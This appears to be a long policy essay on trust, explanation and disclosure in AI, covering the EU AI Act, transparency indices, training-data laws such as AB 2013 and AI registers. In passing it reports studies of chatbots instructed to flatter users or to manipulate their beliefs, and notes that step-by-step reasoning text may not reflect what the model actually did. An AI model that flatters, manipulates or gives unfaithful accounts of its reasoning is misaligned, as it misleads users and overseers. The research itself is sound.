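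The best reply is that ordinary people cannot inspect AI systems and have to depend on substitutes. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* treats the Act's risk categories and certificates as such substitutes. A high-risk system carries the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe, and public authorities oversee the certification process. Someone who relies on a marked system is therefore also relying on the people who are legally responsible for the mark. O'Neill's argument partly supports this reply, since she too thinks that strangers need indirect evidence. The Act also obliges providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which partly answers the complaint about timing.

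The reply succeeds only if the mark depends on the quality of the product, and Jacovi and Miller's causal test is a good way to check this. The mark can support warranted trust if a worse version of the software would have failed the assessment. If the vendor assesses its own product and would have passed the worse version too, the mark is no better than the dashboard. The mark's value therefore depends heavily on how closely the authorities check companies' self-assessments.

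### The two words in AI research

Researchers also confuse trust with trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading academic conferences on AI ethics and fairness. It screened 235 papers that mention trustworthiness and kept 43 that seriously engage with it. Transparency was the most common component of trustworthiness, appearing in 21 of the 43, while safety appeared in only three. Some papers measured trustworthiness with questionnaires or by how often users agreed with the AI. Both methods measure what users think or do, not whether the system deserves their trust. Other papers used technical measures such as precision, and the field has little theory about how the two kinds of measurement relate.

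Of the 43 papers, which include the formal account by Jacovi and Miller, 34 gave no explicit method for verifying or validating their claims about trustworthiness. That number overstates the problem, because about a third of the papers were normative and had less to validate. The nine papers that did include such checks worked in controlled settings, so the review found hardly any evidence from everyday use.

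Confusing trust with trustworthiness benefits companies that sell AI products. If a high score on a trust questionnaire counts as proof of trustworthiness, a company can get that score just by improving its interface. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that providers will volunteer the information users need, since a company that discloses its product's weaknesses loses sales to competitors that don't.

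Duenser and Douglas found the same confusion in a separate set of 172 papers on AI ethics principles, which often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. Of these papers, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, far more than for any other principle. Many assumed that explaining a system would build trust in it. Few examined whether users could understand the explanations, and even fewer whether the explanations were accurate.

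## How disclosure and explanation affect trust

Researchers have often tested the common assumption that explaining a system makes people trust it. Their results are hard to compare because the studies measure three different things. Stated trust is what people report, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is how often they follow the system's advice. Calibration is whether they follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A design can raise stated trust and reliance while making calibration worse.

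### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding the AI always reverses the result. Group A follows 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Group B follows 90% and 50%. Group C follows 80% of both. (All the figures are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
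|---|---|---|---|
| Times the group follows the AI | 94 | 82 | 80 |
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 76 | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong answers overridden, out of 20 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 78 | 82 | 68 |

Group B relies on the AI less than Group A and does better. Group A does worse than if it had followed the AI every time, which would have given it 80 correct decisions. It overrides the AI only six times, and in four of those cases the AI was right. Group B does well because it can tell, to some extent, which of the AI's answers are wrong. Scepticism alone isn't enough, since Group C follows the AI about as often as Group B and gets only 68 decisions right.

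Overriding an AI improves accuracy only if users correct more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, users must be more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Group B is five times as likely, but Group A is only twice as likely. The required ratio rises as the AI becomes more accurate. If it were right in 95 cases out of 100, users would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

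Questionnaires can miss how an AI system affects people, because what people say about a system and how it affects them don't always change together. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had told the chatbot to take the user's side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered stated trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But these warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship.

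The gap between trust and influence may be narrower than the paper's title suggests. The most detailed warning lowered trust in the chatbot's competence by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the first was statistically significant. The evidence for a gap is more convincing for people's willingness to repair the relationship, which the warning left practically unchanged.

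Pointing out specific manipulative tactics seems to protect users better than a general warning. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics to users. Their trust in the chatbot's good intentions was 0.84 standard deviations lower than in a control group, and the chatbot changed their beliefs significantly less. The lower trust was an improvement because the chatbot was manipulative.

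### Explanations and stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from 2017 to 2024, selected from 1,305 search results. Across these studies, the correlation between a system's explainability and users' trust in it was about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect positive one. This is "moderate" according to the abstract but weak on the paper's own scale, which classes correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. A correlation of 0.20 means that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both quantities follow a bell curve, 56 out of 100 people whose system is more explainable than average will trust it more than average, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

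The results behind this average vary widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Based on their figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so a company that adds explanations to its product can't count on even the small average gain in trust.

Of the 90 studies, 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation. A correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already like a system may judge its explanations more favorably.

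More importantly, the calculation does not account for how good the systems were. A study in which a clear explanation persuaded people to trust a faulty product would raise the average as much as one in which the product was sound. By this measure Group A, with 78 correct decisions, could easily look more successful than Group B. Atf and Lewis recognise the problem and advise designers to concentrate on trustworthiness, which they can control. They also quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who point out that understanding a model may lead people to distrust it.

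People may also trust a system for reasons other than disclosure or explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that showed their personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it made little difference to their experience or to whether they meant to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had built it.

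### Explanations as signs of competence

An explanation can help a user tell right answers from wrong ones if she checks its reasoning against the case and notices mistakes. But she may instead take the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and so follow right and wrong answers alike. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) cites earlier experiments that found this second reaction to long written explanations. People tended to believe plausible ones without examining their accuracy or logic.

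The danger is greater because an explanation can be plausible without describing what the system did. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note that many explanations of complex models come from a simpler model that only approximates the original. If the simpler model matched perfectly, nobody would need the original. Language models can also write out their reasoning step by step, but Atf and Lewis cite research showing that this text may not give the real basis for the answer. Afroogh and colleagues' position paper argues that experts should test and certify what a system produces, instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust, though it accepts that explanations can still help developers find bugs.

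Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments show that a user's existing trust in an AI affects whether they accept its advice. Doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, and members of the public answered science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their minds. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When a doctor and the AI initially disagreed, doctors with high trust switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher.

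The researchers then varied when explanations appeared. Doctors who always saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer made less accurate diagnoses than doctors who saw none. The same kind of explanation helped when it appeared only after a user's trust had fallen below 5. At those moments it cut the rejection of correct answers by 13% to 31%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was above 8, showing reasons why the AI might be wrong cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. For the science questions, a compulsory ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance at high trust.

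These are large gains, but they apply only to cases where the user and the AI had disagreed and the user's trust was unusually low or high. Each group also had only 20 doctors. Outside the laboratory, a system would first have to measure how much its user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason asked people to report their trust after every question, and when they tried to infer it from behaviour alone, the estimates were too inaccurate to use. The technique could also be abused. A vendor that wanted recruiters to stop overriding its scores could show them supporting explanations whenever they began to have doubts, even if the doubts were justified.

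### Disclosing where a system fails

A system can also report how likely it is to be wrong, without explaining its reasoning. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Its 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more or less than $80,000 a year, and learned the correct answer after each decision. The researchers varied how much help participants received.

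| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| The prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| The prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The prediction, the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the people who saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than those who worked alone, and on average they also beat the AI. The AI's overall accuracy was of little use by itself because the figure is the same for every case, so it can't help anyone work out which fifth of the predictions are wrong. The average accuracy in the vendor's twelve-page description has the same weakness, even if the vendor measured it honestly.

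The case-by-case figures helped only when they were informative. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's eight errors so that it looked too confident in half of them. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, participants who saw either kind of figure were less likely to follow the errors where the figure was low, but more likely to follow those where it was high. With more overconfident errors, the benefit could have disappeared. In a questionnaire afterwards, the groups that had used the AI did not differ significantly in how far they said they trusted its suggestions, so a study that measured only stated trust would have missed both the benefit and the danger.

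Warning people about a system's weaknesses in advance had a smaller and stranger effect. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and methods, then asked 418 members of the British public to judge an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the areas that had most influenced it. The researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples or both. The fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

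People who had seen this weakness demonstrated trusted the predictions more, giving them an average trust rating of 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.67 among those who had seen no examples. They may have taken the candour as a sign of competence, but the study did not test this. Whether the extra trust was an improvement depends on how often the AI was right. A rating of 0.73 is closer to the AI's accuracy than 0.67 if it was right in 80% of the cases someone saw, but further away if it was right in 60%.

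Ventura and colleagues therefore measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the AI's performance. On average, the introductions accounted for about 3% of the variation in this distance, while the set of 15 images a person happened to receive accounted for about 31%. The researchers conclude that seeing the AI's work matters more than what people learn about it beforehand.

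That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of experience. The AI did better on some sets of images than on others, so the distance would have varied between sets even if everyone had given the same rating every time. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings. The researchers also found no evidence that people became better calibrated as they worked through the 15 images. Participants barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 between their answers. Since the study collected only ratings, it can't show whether anyone would have acted on the AI's predictions. Of the disclosures in these experiments, figures specific to each case have the best supporting evidence.

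### Trust in people who disclose that they use AI

Other experiments test how disclosure affects trust in the person who uses the AI, rather than in the AI. *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, reports 13 experiments in which people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. The experiments covered professors, supervisors, analysts, artists and investment funds, among others. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), an article from the university. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors' trust in companies fell by 18% when the companies' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

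The grading experiment also included a professor who had help from a teaching assistant. Glessmer (2025) explains in a blog post about the article that students trusted this professor more than the one who had used AI, so the loss of trust was not simply a response to delegating the work. People also trusted someone who used AI less than they trusted an AI doing the same task alone. Softer wording, such as a statement that a human had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the loss of trust, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate.

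Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone is behaving properly for their role. People expect certain work to involve human effort and judgement, and disclosing AI use draws attention to a departure from that norm. For their 2026 follow-up article, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they asked 130 Americans about a human resources manager who says that she uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Seventy-six had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. These respondents called the practice unusual, accused her of "taking the easy route", or worried that she would not see "the real person beneath".

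The follow-up also included a preregistered experiment with 94 people, who read a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed one of their colleagues. Those who learned that ChatGPT had drafted it gave the director an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 for those who read nothing about AI. The difference is 0.46 standard deviations, but with so few participants the true effect could be anything from negligible to large. People who knew about ChatGPT also considered the director's methods less typical, and the director less committed and less authentic. This fits the legitimacy explanation, though the experiment cannot show that one judgement led to the next. People also particularly expect personal attention in a dismissal letter. Schilke and Reimann repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

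None of this shows that disclosure reduces trust in AI itself. Students could think that the software grades well and still feel that grading is the professor's job. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI label on a text did not change how much readers trusted the text's quality but made its creator seem less qualified. In the hiring example, the notice on the insurer's careers page might similarly lead applicants to think less of the insurer without changing their opinion of the scores.

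Other researchers have also found that disclosing AI use lowers trust, but not in every context. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites similar results for news and mixed ones for advertising, all from American, Dutch or British samples. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 readers thought less of authors who had used AI, especially for emotional or personal writing, but readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant. Disclosure can also increase trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers speculated about the origin of research abstracts that carried no statement about AI. Disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstracts seem more trustworthy. If readers increasingly suspect AI use everywhere, saying nothing about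 it may reduce trust more than it does now.

The amount of detail in a disclosure also affects trust. In a small experiment reported in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a single line about AI use, or a detailed account. Only the detailed account reduced their trust, but both kinds of disclosure made them check the articles' sources more often. Lower trust can be useful if it leads people to check sources.

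Not disclosing the use of AI is also risky. In Schilke and Reimann's 2025 experiments, people who used AI lost the most trust when somebody else revealed it. In *The disclosure dilemma*, Long (2025) found a similar pattern among 1,500 people who read public health messages. When the messages disclosed from the start that AI had written them, readers found them less credible and remembered 17% less, but the institution kept its credibility. When readers found out only afterwards, their trust in the source fell sharply. Readers who received no disclosure did not suspect that AI was involved.

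Saying nothing about AI use is therefore risky, but it often preserves more trust than disclosure. Suppose a company loses 15% of its customers' trust if it discloses its use of AI and 30% if it is exposed (again, invented figures). It then does better on average by saying nothing as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. Since readers seldom notice well-made AI text by themselves, that chance may be low unless someone is checking. Schilke and Reimann argue that compulsory disclosure also needs robust enforcement, because otherwise people who comply lose trust while those who hide their use of AI keep it.

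## Published documentation and public registers

The vendor's published twelve-page description of its screening software belongs to an established genre. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" for datasets, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet records why the data were collected, what they contain and how they were cleaned. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed with "model cards", short reports on a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and its known limits. Developers of large models now also publish system cards, which describe a finished product, its safeguards and its safety tests. Laws in California and the EU also require summaries of training data.

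Developers write nearly all of these documents about their own work. How much an outsider can check depends mainly on what else the developer releases.

| Document | Usual contents | Who writes it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Origin, contents and cleaning of a dataset | Whoever compiled the dataset | A good deal if the dataset is public, otherwise very little |
| Model card | Intended uses, test results, known limits | The model's developer | The test results, if the developer also releases the test materials |
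| System card | Safety tests and safeguards of a product | The developer, sometimes quoting outside testers | How the product behaves now, but not what happened in tests before release |
| Training-data summary | Broad kinds and sources of data | The developer, under a legal duty | Almost nothing by using the model alone |

Even a test score can be hard to check. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor reports that its software answers 79% of the questions in a public test correctly. If 30% of the questions were also in the training data and the software remembered the answers, it got only 70% of the unfamiliar ones right. To check the score, an outsider would need to know how much the test overlaps with the training data, and would need the code and instructions to run the test again. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies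 on both. Twelve had published test results for their main model's capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and instructions, and no company had adequately disclosed the overlap.

Many of the 13 companies publish a model card or technical report, but the existence of one is a poor guide to what it contains. Six of the 13, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

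### How the transparency index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their general-purpose models, also called foundation models. It began in 2023, and its latest edition, the third, dates from December 2025. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, from the number of users to the protection of whistleblowers.

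Seven of the 23 companies that researchers contacted for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) agreed to write a report covering all 100 indicators. That is 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's own page. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public documents to compile reports for six companies that sent none but seemed too important to omit, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

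Two researchers then scored each of the 1,300 entries independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its provisional scores and had a week to give an initial response, which often led to long email exchanges and meetings. On average, companies corrected, clarified or added to about 19 entries, and this stage raised the average score from about 31 to 41. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into dealing with the researchers.

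IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Openness also varied greatly by topic.

| Topic | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power and energy used in training | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and in which products | 29% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 31% |
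| Risks | 32% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release and updates | 69% |
| Safeguards for those who build on or use the model | 75% |

Incentives explain some of this pattern. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to withhold information about their data, and many regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. All 13 companies publish terms of use, which can help a company defend itself in court. Wan and colleagues nevertheless consider disclosure largely a matter of choice, because IBM earned every point for resources while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

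That conclusion probably underrates how much more disclosure hurts some companies than others. IBM estimates that it spent $10 million on building its Granite 3 8B model. The developers thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it, and they may have more to lose. The kind of customer seems to matter too, since companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points for resources as the rest. A business can ask questions before it signs a contract and go elsewhere if the answers are poor, so it can act as a forum in a way that someone using a free assistant can't.

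### Why the average fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then dropped to 41 in 2025. The researchers changed the test in 2025, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that companies became much more secretive. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging old ones. They also deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. Previously, a company could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

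The companies in the index also changed. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49. Excluding the newcomers removes roughly half of the 17-point drop in the average. Mistral's score fell 37 points, but it wrote its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025.

Some companies became less open. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its main model, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these, which is a decline under any set of indicators. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years lost points, while IBM and Writer gained. The index gives good evidence that disclosure was low in 2025, but much weaker evidence of how far it had fallen.

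### What a point is worth

The index measures whether a company disclosed something, not whether the disclosure is true or the company behaved well. A company that reported paying its data workers badly could earn the same point as one that reported paying them generously. A company can sometimes earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. For example, a developer that trains its model on rented computers earns the point for energy disclosure if it says it doesn't have the figure and names the supplier that does.

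Accurate figures can also give very different impressions when quoted alone. Meta put the emissions from training its model at 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by one accounting method and at zero by another, which counts its purchases of renewable energy.

Scores also depend on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for Germany's public sector, checked the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. Two small Llama models from Meta and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, all of which anyone can download, each scored 31. In the Stanford-led index, which assessed different models with much more demanding questions, both companies were in a middle group that averaged 36 out of 100.

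The highest score in the German benchmark, 38, went to Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI initiative designed with the AI Act in mind. Commercial developers who release downloadable models usually do not fully document the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full documentation is possible, at least for a public body with no trade secrets to protect.

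### Three gaps in disclosure laws

Voluntary disclosure is weakest on training data, so legislators have begun to require it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three ways such a law can fail. A law has a specification gap if the information it requires cannot achieve the law's purpose. It has an enforcement gap if nobody makes companies publish the information or checks that it is correct. It has an outcome gap if companies publish adequate and accurate information but nothing changes. Readers may not understand the information, may have no better product to switch to, or may be unable to put enough pressure on the company.

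To show where the specification gap arises, Shen and colleagues divide data disclosure into five levels.

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, kinds of source, cleaning, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | Does this model's training data contain personal information at all? |
| 1b. Supply-chain information | Who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms | Did the developer license the works it used? |
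| 2a. Membership access | A yes-or-no answer on whether a particular item is in the data | Did the developer use my drawing? |
| 2b. Subset access | A part or sample of the data | Do the data represent the population, if the sample is large and random? |
| 2c. Full access | All the data for one or more stages of development | All of the above |

Legislators have mostly required descriptions, at levels 1a and 1b. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires membership access, which is what most individuals would need.

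Disclosing more about training data would not settle every dispute. Balanced data can still produce unfair results, and a developer can get fair results from unbalanced data by giving extra weight to under-represented groups. For a rejected job applicant, a test comparing the scores of similar CVs with and without a career gap would be more useful than a description of the vendor's training data.

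### Searching for one drawing and one CV

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who make generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, available to the public in California. Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets covering twelve listed topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). These include where the data came from, roughly how many items it contains, when the developer collected it, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

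*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI trained its Grok model on one of her drawings. A summary published under California's AB 2013 may give the source of a dataset and the period when the data was collected. If the dataset is public, she can search it. If it is not, she can learn little more, because AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works.

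The summaries that large companies have posted would help her even less. Shen and colleagues read those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI lists "publicly available data", data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, which covers practically everything a developer could use. Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, saying that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic wrote the most detailed summary and tried to cover every required topic. None of the three is specific enough to show whether a particular person's work or data went into a model.

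The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers must list the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. This is more useful than AB 2013's open-ended summary because every provider must answer the same questions and a large publisher can look for its own website. The illustrator's small portfolio site would probably fall outside the top 10%, and even for a listed site, she could not tell which pictures the developer used.

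She needs membership access, which she can't get by experimenting with the model. A model may have learned from a work without ever reproducing it, so its failure to produce her drawing doesn't show that the drawing was absent from the training data. Even when a model reproduces a text exactly, the text may not have been in the training data. Shen and colleagues cite research in which language models reproduced passages word for word by assembling them from fragments, although the passages themselves were not in the data. Membership is also a vague idea, because the data may contain a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with typing errors, which a search for exact matches would miss.

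The job applicant could have a similar question about her privacy. Suppose she once posted her CV on a public website, and the vendor built its software on another company's language model. A statement that the training data include personal information would tell her only that her CV might be among them. That statement could help her avoid companies that use personal data, if there were good alternatives, but the model's developer would have to tell her whether it used hers. A regulator would then need access to the data to check the answer.

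### Weak penalties and a lawsuit

AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue, but they cannot claim those penalties and must show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure. The illustrator would have to show that she lost money because xAI failed to disclose the drawing, rather than because xAI used it, so she would probably do better to sue for copyright infringement.

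A company that discloses all its training data may provide the evidence for a copyright suit. Anthropic settled one such suit, brought by authors, for $1.5 billion. A developer would have to commit 600,000 violations of AB 2013, at $2,500 each, to owe as much. Courts may yet define a violation broadly, but for now a developer with something to hide has good financial reasons to keep its summary vague.

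The AI Act has a clearer enforcer and heavier penalties. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. But the Act does not give individuals an explicit right to sue, so the illustrator would depend on the Commission to act.

The history of AB 2013 helps explain its specification gap. A legislative committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into AI products. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to evaluate workers and job applicants. After industry objected, legislators reduced "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary", allowed general ranges instead of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI. The law probably does not cover software that reads a CV and produces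 only a score, although hiring was one reason for supporting the bill.

In December 2025 xAI sued over even this reduced duty, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025) and arguing that it unconstitutionally forces companies to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). The appeal court heard arguments on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI.

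xAI contends that the summaries help competitors and that the law never makes clear how they would help consumers. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which summarises a brief filed in support of the law, counters that technology companies control information about systems that shape public life, and that disclosure helps people decide as consumers and citizens. Summaries like OpenAI's undermine both arguments, because competitors and consumers could learn hardly anything from them. A more demanding law would strengthen both the case for disclosure and the trade-secret objection.

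### What happened with nutrition labels

Advocates often compare AI documentation to the nutrition facts on packaged food. Shen and colleagues accept the comparison but find the history of food labels less encouraging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard labels in 1973 so that shoppers could make better choices. In 1994 the agency tested a random sample of products and found that 48% had inaccurate labels for vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, nevertheless stopped random checks. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

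Private lawsuits have not made up for this. American consumers have no federal right to sue over a misleading food label, though competitors do. Shen and colleagues cite the juice company POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola over a drink advertised as containing pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed in 2014, but a jury later found for Coca-Cola, so their description of the suit as successful is only partly right. Meanwhile, federal officials were investigating POM's own claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease.

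Labels can also change behaviour in unwanted ways. After a US law added sesame to the allergens that labels must declare, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much is less risky for companies than declaring too little. An AI developer can protect itself in the same way by stating that its data "may include" copyrighted material, whether or not it has checked.

AI is harder to police than food in that a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a box of cereal, but nobody can recover a full list of training data from a finished model. The small number of companies should make the job easier, however. Only a few dozen train the most widely used models, while the food agencies face hundreds of thousands of claims on packages. A modest team with legal access to the companies' data could inspect every one of them regularly. Mexico enforces its food labels more strictly,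 which suggests that the weaker American record is not inevitable. Shen and colleagues recommend giving one agency responsibility, enough money and penalties that match the scale of the violation.

They also recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities who can interpret them for others. Full details of how a developer collected and processed its data would overwhelm most people, as privacy policies already do.

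### Registers of government systems

Governments increasingly publish lists of the AI systems they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to do so. Canada's federal government released its first register in November 2025, and *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. An entry gives the system's name, purpose, main users, stage of development, capabilities, data sources and results. It also lists the responsible body, the developer and whether the system uses government collections of personal information.

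The register makes some useful facts public in one place for the first time. Government employees are the intended users of 86% of the systems. Federal bodies developed 43% of the systems and outside vendors developed 38%, with Microsoft supplying 46 systems. About 39% were already in use and 44% were still in development. People worried about the government's dependence on foreign technology can now use these figures as a starting point.

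The entries are much less informative about how officials use the systems. They seldom explain what training staff receive, how staff should treat an uncertain result or how free they are to disagree with it. Almost a quarter do not specify their data practices. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags travellers and goods as high-risk, draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry barely explains how officers review the flags. A stopped traveller could not tell from the entry whether an officer had to act on the flag or only consider it.

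Other entries use confident wording that obscures uncertainty. One system uses computer vision to verify identity documents for social insurance numbers "when certain criteria are met". The entry does not discuss poor photographs or new kinds of forgery, which staff would presumably have to deal with. Some entries more candidly describe their systems as pilots or experiments.

Das and colleagues conclude that the register presents AI systems as reliable tools rather than as sources of decisions that people can contest. They analysed what officials wrote and did not observe the systems in use, so an entry that doesn't mention training or review does not show that the agency has none. The register's stated purposes include avoiding duplicated work and helping departments find efficiencies, and a short inventory may be enough for these. Such an inventory does not help people who want to challenge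 a decision, although the government also presents the register as a commitment to transparency.

Since 2019, Canada has required federal bodies that use automated decision systems to assess the likely effects on people's rights and publish the results. Das and colleagues found few completed assessments mentioned in the register, and they cite a separate study that found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Not every tool needs an assessment, so 4% is not the compliance rate, but it suggests that a person affected by a listed system will usually find no published assessment of it.

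It is even harder to judge whether a register is complete. Only 42 of more than 200 federal bodies appear in Canada's register. The others may use no AI or may have failed to report it, and readers cannot tell which from the register. Because Das and colleagues already knew of Chinook from other sources, they noticed that this tool, which the immigration department uses to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, is not listed under that name. The department has maintained that Chinook contains no AI. If so, its absence is consistent with the rules, but those rules leave out a tool that helps to process large numbers of applications.

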